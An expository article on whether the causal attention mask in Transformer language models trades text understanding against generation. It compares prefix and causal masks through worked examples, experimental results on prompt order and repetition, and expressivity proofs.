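# Causal and Prefix Language Models: Whether the Attention Mask Trades Understanding Against Generation

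## Attention masks and the ways to arrange a language model

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Most well-known ones write by choosing one likely word, or piece of a word, at a time. Causal language models and prefix language models are two versions of the same neural network, the Transformer. In a causal language model (causal LM), each piece of text can draw only on itself and what comes before it. In a prefix language model (prefix LM), the pieces of the input, such as a question or a news article, can all draw on one another, and the left-to-right restriction applies only to the output. Most large models of the 2020s are causal. Researchers have often described the causal design as a trade-off that gives up some accuracy at understanding text in return for better writing. The two designs differ only in the attention mask, a table of zeros and minus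 infinities that sets which pieces of text each piece can draw on.

### Self-attention and the mask

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer for machine translation. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 37,000 entries in the paper's English–German system). The network looks up a vector for each token, a list of numbers learned in training (512 in the basic model), and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers with the same structure. Each layer outputs one vector per position, and after the last layer the vector for a word like "bank" usually carries some information about the words around it.

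A layer has a feed-forward part, which transforms each position's vector separately, and a self-attention part. In a single stack, only self-attention moves information from one position to another. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, write its output at position i as a weighted average, yᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ, where xⱼ comes from position j and wᵢⱼ is its weight. The layer multiplies each incoming vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of query i and key j, divided by the square root of their length d, gives a score for the pair. The softmax function exponentiates the scores for position i and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives positive weights that add up to one, which the layer uses to average the values. A real layer does this several times in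 parallel with different matrices (eight times in the 2017 model) and combines the results.

The attention mask comes in just before the softmax. Dong, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Unified Language Model Pre-training for Natural Language Understanding and Generation*, give the whole operation as

softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M) V

where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all positions, and M is the mask, with one row and one column per position. A 0 in row i, column j leaves the score alone. A −∞ forbids the connection, because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, and the other weights in the row grow to fill the gap. Suppose that a position has scores of 2, 1 and 1. The weights come to about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Add −∞ to the last score and they become 0.73, 0.27 and 0. Nothing in the mask is learned, and changing it adds no parameters to the network.

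It is convenient to say that position i "sees" position j when the mask has a 0 in that cell. The masks that matter here then have short rules:

- **Fully visible mask:** position i sees every position j.
- **Causal mask:** position i sees position j only if j ≤ i.
- **Prefix mask, with a prefix of length p:** position i sees position j only if j ≤ max(i, p).

The other two masks are special cases of the prefix mask, which is causal when p = 1 and fully visible when p equals the length of the text.

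Suppose a model translates "bank of the river" into German as "das Ufer", and each word is one token. The input has four tokens, so p = 4, and the output has two. In the table, the six digits in each group correspond to positions 1 to 6 in order. A digit is 1 if the token in that row can attend to the position and 0 if it cannot.

| Position and token | Fully visible | Causal | Prefix, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
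| 1 bank | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 2 of | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 3 the | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 4 river | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 0 0 |
| 5 das | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
| 6 Ufer | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 |

The causal and prefix masks differ in only six of the 36 cells, all of them inside the input. Only under the prefix mask can "bank" attend to "river", the word that shows which kind of bank is meant. The output tokens attend to the entire input under both masks, and in the first layer the two masks give exactly the same result at "das". The results differ from the second layer on, because "das" then averages over input vectors that were computed from different words under the two masks.

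### Four architectures

A causal LM is a single stack of layers with the causal mask throughout. Input and output form one sequence. After the last layer, the vector at each position gives a probability for every token that might come next, so in the example the vector at "river" is used to predict "das" and the vector at "das" is used to predict "Ufer". To generate text, the program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and repeats. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, call this design a causal decoder and note that it does not process the input and the output separately.

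A prefix LM, or non-causal decoder, uses the same stack as a causal LM but with a prefix mask. Raffel and colleagues calculate that it has as many parameters and needs as much computation as the causal version, which makes the two unusually easy to compare.

The original Transformer was an encoder-decoder, which has two stacks of layers. The encoder processes the input with full visibility. The decoder writes the output under a causal mask, and each of its layers has an extra attention step through which every output position sees all of the encoder's vectors. Raffel and colleagues point out that an encoder-decoder is nearly the same as a prefix LM if its stacks share parameters and a single attention step covers both input and output. If the stacks have separate parameters, an encoder-decoder has about twice as many parameters as a single-stack model that needs the same computation, so a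 comparison between the two cannot match both parameter count and computation.

An encoder-only model has one stack, in which every token can attend to every other token. The best-known example is BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google. Such a model returns one vector for each input token. These vectors are enough to label a text or mark a passage in it, but they offer no natural way to continue the text.

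Why must a model that writes token by token be causal over its output? While it writes, the later tokens do not exist yet. In training they do exist, because the network receives a whole text at once and predicts all of its tokens in a single pass. *The boy ate the apple* is, more or less, the example in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026): a network that has to predict "apple" must not have "apple" in view. If it did, it would learn to copy the answer, and it would then fail at the moment of writing, when there is nothing to copy. Hiding only the next token would not be enough. Devlin and colleagues observe that in a network of several layers a word could reach its own prediction indirectly, through its neighbours. The causal mask closes the indirect routes too, since no position in any layer takes in anything from its right. The network's predictions then multiply into a proper probability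 for the whole text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This argument applies only to the tokens that the model has to predict. When a user supplies the input, the model doesn't have to predict it, so letting the input tokens see one another leaks no answer. The survey *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) repeats the usual view that full visibility is ideal for classification but unsuitable for generation, because training exposes the future tokens. That is a fair objection to generating text with an encoder-only model, but it doesn't apply to the prefix mask or to every kind of generation. Diffusion language models, for example, start from a noisy version of the whole output and clean it up over several steps, and *Bifocal Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes existing ones in which every position sees every other throughout.

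### Objectives, stages of training and kinds of task

The mask determines what each position can draw on, and the training objective determines what the network has to predict. *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) treats the objective as a separate factor from the architecture. Raffel and colleagues illustrate objectives with the sentence "Thank you for inviting me to your party last week." Under the next-token objective, the network predicts every token from those before it. Under the prefix objective, the network is given the sentence up to some point, say after "inviting", and predicts only the rest. Under a denoising objective, some words, say "for inviting" and "last", are replaced with placeholders, and the network restores them. BERT's masked language modeling and the span corruption that Raffel and colleagues use are both forms of denoising.

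The objectives also differ in how much of each text contributes to the loss. According to Wang and colleagues, the loss covers all tokens for the next-token objective, half of them on average for the prefix objective with a random split, and the removed 15% for denoising.

Researchers usually pair the causal mask with next-token prediction and full visibility with denoising, but not always. Raffel and colleagues trained a causal stack by denoising, and Wang and colleagues compared six combinations of architecture and objective. Next-token prediction makes no sense inside a visible prefix, where each token can see its own target, so Wang and colleagues drop the loss there. A researcher who switches from a causal to a prefix mask therefore tends to change the objective as well, and computes the loss on fewer tokens.

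The usual vocabulary makes it harder to separate the attention mask from the training objective. *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses "encoder" for models pretrained by masked language modeling and "decoder" for models pretrained by next-token prediction. Okada and colleagues turn both into sentence embedders, which produce one vector per sentence for search and similar tasks, and remove the decoders' causal mask in the process. With half a billion parameters and matched Japanese training data, the encoder averaged 62.07 on their benchmark and the decoder 57.13. Neither model had a causal mask when tested, so the mask at that stage cannot explain the gap. The cause might be the objective, the mask during pretraining, or differences in layer design that Okada and colleagues say they did not control.

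The result of a comparison may also depend on the stage at which the models are tested. *Pretraining* is the first phase of training, on large amounts of unlabeled text. *Fine-tuning* continues the training on labeled examples of a particular task or, in multitask fine-tuning, on many tasks phrased as prompts. A *zero-shot test* uses a prompt alone, with no training on the task. In *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues pretrained OpenAI's first GPT model on more than 7,000 unpublished books and fine-tuned it on each task, usually for three passes over the examples. They also tested it zero-shot. To classify a sentence's sentiment, they appended the word "very" and checked whether the model gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word.

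In an understanding task, the model gives a short answer about a given text. In one example from MNLI, a standard test of inference, the premise is "I hate pigeons" and the hypothesis is "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." The correct answer is "entailment", rather than "contradiction" or "neutral". In a generation task, the model writes text that is then scored. For the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, the model summarizes a news article, and ROUGE measures how much its summary overlaps with a reference summary.

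The names "understanding" and "generation" describe how one scores the answer. They are a poor guide to what the task demands, since summarizing an article well also requires understanding it. Dong and colleagues even used one dataset, CoQA, for both. It contains conversational questions about passages, and they counted the task as understanding when the model marked the answer in the passage and as generation when it wrote the answer out. In the text-to-text format of Raffel and colleagues, the model writes even a class label as a word.

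### How the models came to be divided

The 2017 Transformer was used for translation, where input and output are separate. The single-stack version came from an effort to handle longer inputs. In *Generating Wikipedia by Summarizing Long Sequences*, Liu, Saleh and colleagues (2018) wanted to generate the opening section of a Wikipedia article from its cited sources and web search results. Their encoder-decoder did best with 500 to 1,000 input tokens and could not learn at 2,000. So they dropped the encoder, joined input and output with a separator token, and trained the remaining stack as an ordinary language model. This version kept improving up to 4,000 tokens, where their hardware ran out of memory, and a variant with compressed attention reached 11,000.

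Raffel and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both credit the prefix LM to Liu and colleagues (2018). That seems to be a mistake, or at least the 2018 text does not support it. Liu and colleagues' formula predicts every token, including those of the input, from the tokens before it. Under a prefix mask, predicting the input would be trivial, so they describe a causal LM. Liu and Shazeer were also among Raffel's co-authors, so they may have had an unpublished variant in mind. Dong and colleagues' 2019 mask is clearly a prefix mask, with full visibility inside a source segment and causal visibility after it.

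In 2018, GPT adopted the decoder of Liu and colleagues, with 12 layers. In their title, Radford and colleagues presented it as a way to improve language understanding, although people later labeled such models differently. They tested it on 12 datasets covering inference, question answering, sentence similarity and classification, none of which required it to compose a text. GPT set new records on nine of them.

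Later that year, Devlin and colleagues criticized this use of a causal model. They argued that reading only left to right is less than ideal for judging sentences and could be "very harmful" for tasks such as finding an answer in a passage, where the words on both sides matter. They made the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT and described the two networks as nearly identical apart from the mask. This BERT averaged 79.6 on the GLUE understanding tasks, against 75.1 for GPT. The result was strong evidence for BERT as a whole but weaker evidence about masks, because BERT also had a different objective and was trained on Wikipedia as well as books.

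BERT and its relatives then became the standard models for understanding, and the later GPT models became the standard for generation. Dong and colleagues wrote in 2019 that BERT's bidirectional attention made it difficult to use for generation. Recent surveys and guides still divide the models this way. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) assigns encoder-only models to understanding and decoder-only models to generation, with encoder-decoders combining the two, while *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes three variants "optimized for different tasks". In practice, causal LMs are now used for general-purpose work that includes both understanding and generation. Zhang and colleagues attribute this shift mostly to the success of GPT rather than to any inability of encoder-decoders. If they are right, the dominance of causal LMs doesn't prove that their design is better.

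### The claim in four premises

Spelled out, the supposed trade-off needs all of the following:

1. Causal masking weakens the model's reading of its input.
2. The weaker reading costs accuracy on understanding tasks.
3. A visible prefix costs generation ability.
4. The mask is responsible for these differences, and not the training objective or the training regime.

Premise 1 is close to a description of the design. Raffel and colleagues call the causal representation of the input "unnecessarily limited", and Wang and colleagues call it "inherently weaker". These descriptions are based on the shape of the mask rather than on measurements. Premise 2 does not necessarily follow, because the output positions still attend to the whole input and might recover what the earlier positions missed.

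The early papers offer little support for premise 3, but without it there is no trade, and the causal mask is only a handicap. Dong and colleagues' remark about BERT concerns a model with no causal attention, whereas a prefix LM generates its output under the same masking rule as a causal LM. If a visible prefix does harm generation, it must do so less directly, for instance by reducing the number of tokens the model learns from.

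Premise 4 is the hardest to test, as Devlin and colleagues' own control experiment illustrates. They trained a left-to-right version of BERT and compared it with a two-way version, using the same data and fine-tuning for both and leaving out BERT's secondary training task. The left-to-right model's accuracy on MNLI was 82.1, compared with 83.9 for the two-way model. On SQuAD, where the model has to locate an answer in a passage, it scored 77.8, compared with 87.9. But the left-to-right model had a causal mask and a next-token objective, while the two-way model had full visibility and a denoising objective, so we can't tell how much of the ten-point gap on SQuAD came from the mask and how much from the objective.

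## What a causal mask hides from the model and what it does not

Premise 1, that a causal mask weakens the model's reading of its input, rests on an argument by Raffel and colleagues. When a causal model generates its output, it attends to input vectors that were each computed without the later input. They note that researchers had already made the same complaint about recurrent networks, an older design, that read the input in only one direction.

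With a causal mask, the last input token and every output token can still attend to the whole input, so the model has access to every word when it answers. But it cannot use a later token to revise the vector of an earlier one. How much this matters depends on how well later positions can compensate.

### An ambiguous word, layer by layer

In the earlier example, "bank of the river", every layer under the causal mask computes the vector at "bank" from that word alone. Even in a model with 50 layers, the final vector at "bank" contains no information about the river. At "river", the first layer can attend to "bank" and form a vector that represents a riverside. Later layers can refine that vector before the model predicts the first German word from it, so the mask does not prevent a correct translation.

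Under the prefix mask, the first layer can resolve the meaning of "bank", and every position can use the result from the second layer on. The causal model has to resolve it at "river" or at an output position, where the vector must also store other information. This makes little difference in a four-word phrase, but in a long contract whose last pages define the terms used on the first, the later positions have to store many such corrections, and the output tokens have to retrieve them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) uses the term "over-squashing" for the extreme case, in which the last token has to represent everything before it.

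### A question before or after its passage

Suppose a passage includes the sentence "Maria sold the house," and the question is who sold it. If the question comes last, the network processes "Maria" without knowing that the seller will matter, and the question's tokens have to retrieve her name afterwards. If the question comes first, the vector at "Maria" can encode the match immediately, but the question's own vectors contain nothing from the passage. Under a causal mask, whichever comes first can't attend to the other, while a prefix mask lets the passage and question attend to each other.

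In experiments, models mostly answer more accurately when the passage comes before the question, although one might expect the reverse. In *It Is Not About What You Say* (2024), Shaier, Hunter and Wense gave models the same material in both orders. Accuracy averaged 49.90% with the passage first and 36.44% with the question first. For GPT-J on the Natural Questions dataset, the figures were 64.5% and 33.3%. In two cases the passage-first order did slightly worse.

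In *Lost in the Prompt Order*, Ok and Lee (2026) gave multiple-choice reading tests to 21 causal models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models averaged 69.26% when the passage came before the question and answer options, and 54.54% when it came after them. The gap was six or seven points for passages of about 70 tokens and more than 20 points for longer ones. It also appeared when models wrote their own answers instead of choosing an option.

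Ok and Lee considered three explanations. The models might simply not be used to the second order. In that case instruction-tuned models, which have met the passage-first format more often, should show a larger gap than untuned ones, but the gaps were about equal (14.12 and 14.70 points). Five examples in the unusual order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. The models might also have forgotten the options by the end of the passage, but they could repeat 94.7% of them. That left the causal mask, under which the vectors of the options contain nothing from a passage that follows them. To test this, Ok and Lee interfered with the models and the prompts:

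| Prompt | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Passage, question, options | 69.26 |
| Same, but the options cannot attend to the passage | 42.46 |
| Question, options, passage | 54.54 |
| Same, with option vectors copied from the passage-first run | 60.49 |
| Same, with the options repeated after the passage | 62.76 |

The last two rows are good evidence that one-sided vectors hurt performance, because the answer position could always attend to the entire prompt. The second row is harder to interpret. The models scored about as well with no passage as with the passage last, but blocking the connection pushed their scores well below that level. Part of the drop therefore probably comes from running the models under a mask that was never used in their training.

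Models that read in both directions are much less sensitive to the order. The gap was 2.30 points for Flan-T5, a family of encoder-decoders, and close to zero for Dream, a 7-billion-parameter diffusion language model. BERT and its relatives had a gap of 0.02 points, but a remark in the appendix suggests that they were nearly guessing, which would also produce almost no gap. FalconMamba, which has no attention mechanism but processes text from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points, so the problem seems to come from one-way reading, whether or not an attention mask enforces it.

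Still, the mask can't be the whole explanation. Ok and Lee argue that when the passage comes last, the model has to compare options and evidence in a single final step. But the passage tokens can then attend to the options, so the model could make the comparison as it processes the passage. In either order, the mask lets whichever part comes second attend to the first, but not the reverse. This explains why order matters, but not why one order is so much worse. Nor does it explain why the gap between the two orders was 22.4 points when the right answer was option A and only 9.9 when it was option D, since none of the four options can attend to a passage that comes after them.

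### Giving the input twice

Giving the model the input twice is a simple way to test premise 1 without changing the model. If the input has n tokens, token i of the second copy is at position n + i and can attend to the entire first copy. In "bank of the river bank of the river", the second "bank" can attend to the first "river". If one-sided vectors do harm, the second copy should help. Repeating the input doubles the size of the key-value cache (the stored results that later tokens reuse) and roughly quadruples the attention computation over the input.

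Repeating only the question takes less computation. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Nelson Liu and colleagues tested this by putting the query both before and after the data. When the query came only at the end, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy at finding one entry among 300 key-value pairs fell as low as 45.6%, depending on the entry's position. Adding the query at the start raised accuracy to 100%. The same change made little difference when the model had to answer questions from several documents.

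*Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (Springer, Kotha and colleagues, 2024) reports better sentence embeddings from repeating the whole input. Early vectors matter here because a common method averages the vectors of all tokens. Under a causal mask, the first three words have identical vectors in "She loves summer but dislikes the heat" and "She loves summer for the warm evenings", which makes the sentences look more alike than they are.

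Springer and colleagues ran a controlled test in which Mistral-7B received each sentence twice in a row. They compared a query sentence with two others that began with the same words. One ended with a paraphrase of the query's second half, and the other ended with a different meaning. They averaged only the vectors for the shared beginning in the second copy. These averages would have been identical if each sentence had appeared only once, because a causal mask hides later words from earlier ones. Instead, the paraphrase's average was usually closer to the query's, so information from the end of the sentence had reached the vectors for its beginning.

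On real data, the gain from repetition was much smaller after fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, repetition raised Mistral-7B's average on part of MTEB, a standard embedding benchmark, from 45.88 to 55.07. After Springer and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the same data with one copy of the input and with two, it scored 63.98 and 64.68 on the full benchmark. For these fine-tuned models they used only the last token's vector, which can attend to the whole input even without repetition, and they could not fully explain why any gain remained. A version of Mistral-7B that they fine-tuned without its causal mask scored 64.23, between the other two.

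One of their comparisons supports the reply to Raffel and colleagues. Without fine-tuning, the last token's vector was a poor embedding, averaging 32.52. With a prompt requesting a one-word summary of the sentence, it averaged 54.96, practically the same as repetition. The last position can hold the meaning of the whole sentence when the model is prompted to summarize it.

Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested repetition on reasoning problems with a prompt that gives the question, adds "Read the question again:" and repeats it. They ran 112 experiments on 14 datasets. When OpenAI's text-davinci-003 answered without a prompt to reason, rereading raised its accuracy by an average of 3.81 points on arithmetic, 2.51 on commonsense questions and 1.85 on symbolic tasks. Rereading improved ChatGPT's accuracy in 71% of its experiments but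 lowered it in others, for example from 63.78% to 59.45% on a set of algebra problems. Two or three readings usually worked best, and more lowered the scores.

The wording of the prompt mattered too. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, ChatGPT scored 77.79% when the prompt gave the question once, 78.09% when it gave the question twice, and 79.45% when it also told the model to read the question again. Most of this gain came from the instruction rather than the second copy.

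In a cleaner test, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*) repeated the bare prompt for seven commercial models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with instructions not to reason. Repetition did significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none, although the threshold for significance was a lenient 10%. The gains were larger when the answer options came before the question, as the mask explanation predicts. Padding the prompts with periods to the same length as the repeated ones did not help, so the extra length alone cannot be the cause.

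Repeating the prompt can greatly improve accuracy on a task that suits it. Leviathan and colleagues gave the models a list of 50 names and then asked for the 25th. Repetition raised the accuracy of Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite from 21.33% to 97.33%. In the first copy of the prompt, the names come before the question, so their vectors cannot depend on it.

Shaier's *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports a weaker result: repeating only the question on three question-answering datasets produced neither gain nor loss. That doesn't contradict the mask explanation, because the passage, usually the longer part of the input, still appeared only once.

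Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PARTREP*, found a modest gain from repeating entire prompts. Qwen2.5-3B's average on seven benchmarks rose from 66.9 to 68.5, although its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.5 to 60.3. They then trained a small extra network to pick out the 15% of tokens that the model would find hardest to predict. Repeating only these tokens, after a line telling the model to pay attention to them, gave an average of 68.3 with a key-value cache about 59% of the size that full repetition needs. Appending a summary of the prompt instead gave 67.9. Since repeating these tokens does almost as well as repeating the whole prompt, some of the benefit of repetition may come from emphasis rather than from two-way reading.

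### Written reasoning as a substitute

Most of the gain from repetition disappears when recent models reason in writing before they answer. Leviathan and colleagues ran 28 further comparisons with models asked to think step by step. Repetition won five, lost one and tied 22. In older experiments by Xu and colleagues, repetition still helped text-davinci-003 when it was prompted to reason step by step, adding 2.22 points on arithmetic, 1.23 on commonsense questions and 5.25 on symbolic tasks.

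Written reasoning can serve the same purpose as a second copy of the prompt because its tokens come after the whole prompt and can attend to all of it. Later tokens can then attend to the reasoning. If a model starts its reasoning with "The question is about the bank of a river", it has produced a second "bank" whose vector can reflect the entire question. Leviathan and colleagues observe that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning often restate parts of the prompt, so repeating the prompt in the input adds little. The older models may have restated less, which would explain why they still benefited.

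*Echoes as Anchors* (2026) adds some evidence from attention in such models. On GSM8K, they attended more strongly to the opening of their own answer, where the restatement appears, when they solved the problem than when they failed. This is only a correlation, and more copying isn't always better. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2 on math problems with prompts of about 64,000 tokens. Accuracy was 55–64% when the overlap between reasoning and prompt was below 0.4 on the study's measure, but fell to 11% and then to zero as overlap rose above that. Harder problems may cause both the copying and the errors.

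When Ok and Lee had models reason in writing on their question-order problem, the average gap between the two orders fell from 14.72 to 7.47 points. Both orders scored lower with reasoning (58.11% and 50.64%) than without it, though Ok and Lee warn that the two sets of scores come from different scoring methods. The result is more convincing for Gemini 3 Flash, a stronger model, whose gap shrank from 11.84 to 1.97 points. For capable models that reason before answering, the main disadvantage of the causal mask may therefore be the extra tokens they generate.

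### What each kind of Transformer can compute

Experiments with trained models can't settle whether a loss is unavoidable. Several proofs address this question by showing which functions a Transformer could compute with some choice of weights.

Padding the input with blank tokens is the theoretical counterpart of repeating it. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a causal Transformer can exactly reproduce a fully visible one of the same depth if the input ends in enough blank tokens. For n input tokens and ℓ layers, it needs ℓn blanks. Each layer writes its results into a new block of n positions, and every position in that block can attend to the complete block before it. A 32-layer network would therefore need 32 extra blocks, while repeating the input once adds only one. The proof assumes an idealized form of attention that averages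 only over the positions with the highest score. It also shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. In Leviathan and colleagues' control experiment, padding the input with periods did not improve the models' results.

Conversely, *On the Reasoning Abilities of Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) proves that a fully visible network with 2L + 1 layers and roughly n² blank tokens can reproduce a causal network with L layers.

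Without such extras, neither design can do everything the other can. In *ENTP*, Ewer, Chae and colleagues (2024) studied a Transformer that predicts the next token while letting every position attend to all the text so far. It must recompute every vector each time a token is added. With one layer, this design is equivalent to a causal Transformer. With two or more, each design can compute some functions that the other cannot at the same size. These theorems require exact agreement on inputs that can be any real vectors, whereas a practical model has a finite vocabulary and only needs to be approximately right. Ewer and colleagues call the assumptions "not necessarily very realistic".

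Their more concrete example is a counting task called Count3. Given the numbers x₁ to xₙ, the network must return the number of pairs (i, j) for which xᵢ + xⱼ + xₙ is divisible by n, modulo n. The divisor changes with every new number, so a causal network cannot reuse its earlier results. Ewer and colleagues show that a causal network of fixed width needs depth proportional to n, while a fully visible network needs only constant depth. The result for causal networks assumes a conjecture about how much time or memory any algorithm needs for the task. They also show that a causal network could solve Count3 by first writing a number of intermediate tokens proportional to n.

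They then trained small networks to extend a sequence of 16 random numbers to 64 by the Count3 rule. The fully visible network was almost perfect. The causal network failed. A prefix LM with the first 16 numbers as its prefix also failed, as expected, because it is causal over everything it generates. If the whole sequence were input and the task asked for a single count, a prefix LM would be equivalent to the fully visible network and could solve the task in principle.

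Ewer and colleagues trained a fully visible network and a causal one to predict the next token on ordinary web text. The fully visible network reached a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of 104.6, and the causal one 110.5. Since the objective was the same, this small difference comes from the mask and the recomputation that full visibility requires. But both models were weak, and the recomputation increases the computation needed to generate n tokens from the order of n² to n³.

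In *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, Chen, Peng and Wu (2024) proved a separation between causal and fully visible networks without relying on a conjecture. Their task is a chain of L table lookups, where each lookup after the first requires the previous result and a piece of a query. The tables come first in the prompt and the query last, so under a causal mask the positions that hold the tables cannot attend to the query and cannot combine any steps in advance. A causal network with L layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt length, but one with L + 1 layers does not. A fully visible network needs only on the order of log L layers, and a causal network that writes out its intermediate results needs only one.

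The theorem describes what happens as prompts grow without limit. It rules out causal networks in which the product of the number of attention heads, their dimension and the bits per value is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the prompt length in tokens and L is the number of layers. For two layers and a prompt of a million tokens, that bound is about 1.06, and every practical network exceeds it. So the mask can in principle make more layers necessary, but the theorem does not limit the models in use. Proofs about linear regression from examples in the prompt cover a more familiar situation.

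## A provable cost when the prompt contains worked examples

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. A user might write "great film: positive" and "I fell asleep: negative", then add "I'd watch it again:" for the model to label. GPT-3, a causal LM, made the technique well known in 2020. With a causal mask, the model processes the first of ten examples without reference to the other nine, but can draw on all nine when it processes the tenth. With a prefix mask, all ten examples can attend to one another.

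In *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning* (2023), Ding, Levinboim and colleagues proved that this inequality reduces the accuracy of a simplified Transformer. They then looked for the same effect in trained models, including large ones from Google.

### One layer as one step of gradient descent

The task in the proof is linear regression. The prompt contains n pairs, each with an input vector xᵢ and a number yᵢ, followed by a query input whose number the model has to predict. The standard method, least squares, chooses the weight vector w that minimizes the sum of the squared errors (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)². Gradient descent can find this w by starting from w = 0 and repeatedly moving a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest.

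The network uses linear self-attention, which drops the softmax and uses the raw dot products as weights. Each pair occupies one token. Ding and colleagues set the network's weights by hand, following a 2023 construction by von Oswald and colleagues, so that the score between tokens i and j is xᵢ·xⱼ. Each token also stores a number δ, which starts as the label y. At every layer, the network subtracts (η/n) Σᵢ δᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ) from δⱼ, where η sets the step size. Under full visibility, δⱼ after k layers exactly equals the error yⱼ − w·xⱼ after k steps of gradient descent. The query's δ starts at 0 and ends as minus the prediction.

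With a prefix mask, all positions share one weight vector, and each layer performs the update

w ← w + (η/n) Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

With a causal mask, the sum at position j has to stop at j. Each position then has its own weight vector:

wⱼ ← wⱼ + (η/n) Σᵢ₌₁ʲ (yᵢ − wᵢ·xᵢ) xᵢ

The query attends to all n examples under both masks, and the causal network uses wₙ to make its prediction. But the errors that go into wₙ come from n different weight vectors, and the early vectors are based on very few examples.

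The prefix update comes to rest when Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ = 0, which is the condition for least squares. If η is small enough, the remaining error shrinks geometrically from layer to layer. The causal network also converges geometrically, but to a different point. Ding and colleagues prove that its final weight vectors satisfy

wⱼ₊₁ = wⱼ + (yⱼ₊₁ − wⱼ·xⱼ₊₁) xⱼ₊₁ / ‖xⱼ₊₁‖²

This is a form of online gradient descent, which goes through the examples once, correcting the weights after each one using that example alone. If we take the dot product of both sides with xⱼ₊₁, then since xⱼ₊₁·xⱼ₊₁ equals ‖xⱼ₊₁‖², the right-hand side becomes wⱼ·xⱼ₊₁ + yⱼ₊₁ − wⱼ·xⱼ₊₁, which is yⱼ₊₁. So the causal solution always fits the latest example exactly, even if this spoils the fit to earlier ones, and its prediction depends on which example comes last.

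### Two examples that disagree

Suppose the prompt contains two examples with the same input and different labels, (x = 1, y = 2) and then (x = 1, y = 0). Least squares minimizes (2 − w)² + (0 − w)² and gives w = 1, the average of the two labels. The causal rule gives w₁ = 2 after the first example and w₂ = 2 + (0 − 2) = 0 after the second. If the order of the examples is reversed, the causal rule gives 0 and then 2.

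The following table applies the two update rules layer by layer, with η = 1. It lists the weight that the query would use.

| Layers | Prefix, either order | Causal, labels 2 then 0 | Causal, labels 0 then 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.875 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.19 | 1.97 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | 2 |

After one layer, both masks give the same prediction, because the query has attended to both labels and neither example has yet influenced the other. Under the prefix mask, the errors of the two examples are then +1 and −1, and they cancel in every later layer. Under the causal mask, the example with label 2 can't attend to the other example, so its error gradually falls to zero. The other example's error is then unbalanced and pulls the weight all the way to that example's label, so in this case additional layers make the causal prediction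 worse.

More examples would not help here either. If the labels keep alternating between 2 and 0, least squares stays at or near 1, but the causal answer keeps jumping between 2 and 0 because its step size, 1/‖x‖², stays the same for every example. With a step of 1/j at example j, the same rule would compute a running average and settle at 1. Ding and colleagues point out that online gradient descent is known to reach the optimum only if its steps shrink in a similar way. They also analyzed a causal version that divides by j instead of n inside the network, but its final steps do not shrink either, and it converges even more slowly.

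The damage in this example depends on the labels contradicting each other. When all the labels come from one linear rule without noise, fitting the newest example exactly never increases the error, because each correction removes the part of the remaining error that lies along the new input. *Towards Understanding the Universality of Transformers for Next-Token Prediction* (Sander and Peyré, 2024) studies a closely related causal update and links it to a method for solving linear equations that Kaczmarz published in 1937. For several families of sequences in which each vector is a fixed function of the previous one, including rotations, it proves that the predictions of a causal Transformer with suitable weights converge to the true next vector as the sequence grows. It leaves noisy sequences to future work. A causal network can therefore fall short of the least-squares solution, which is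 what "optimal" refers to in the title of Ding and colleagues' paper, and still find the right answer eventually.

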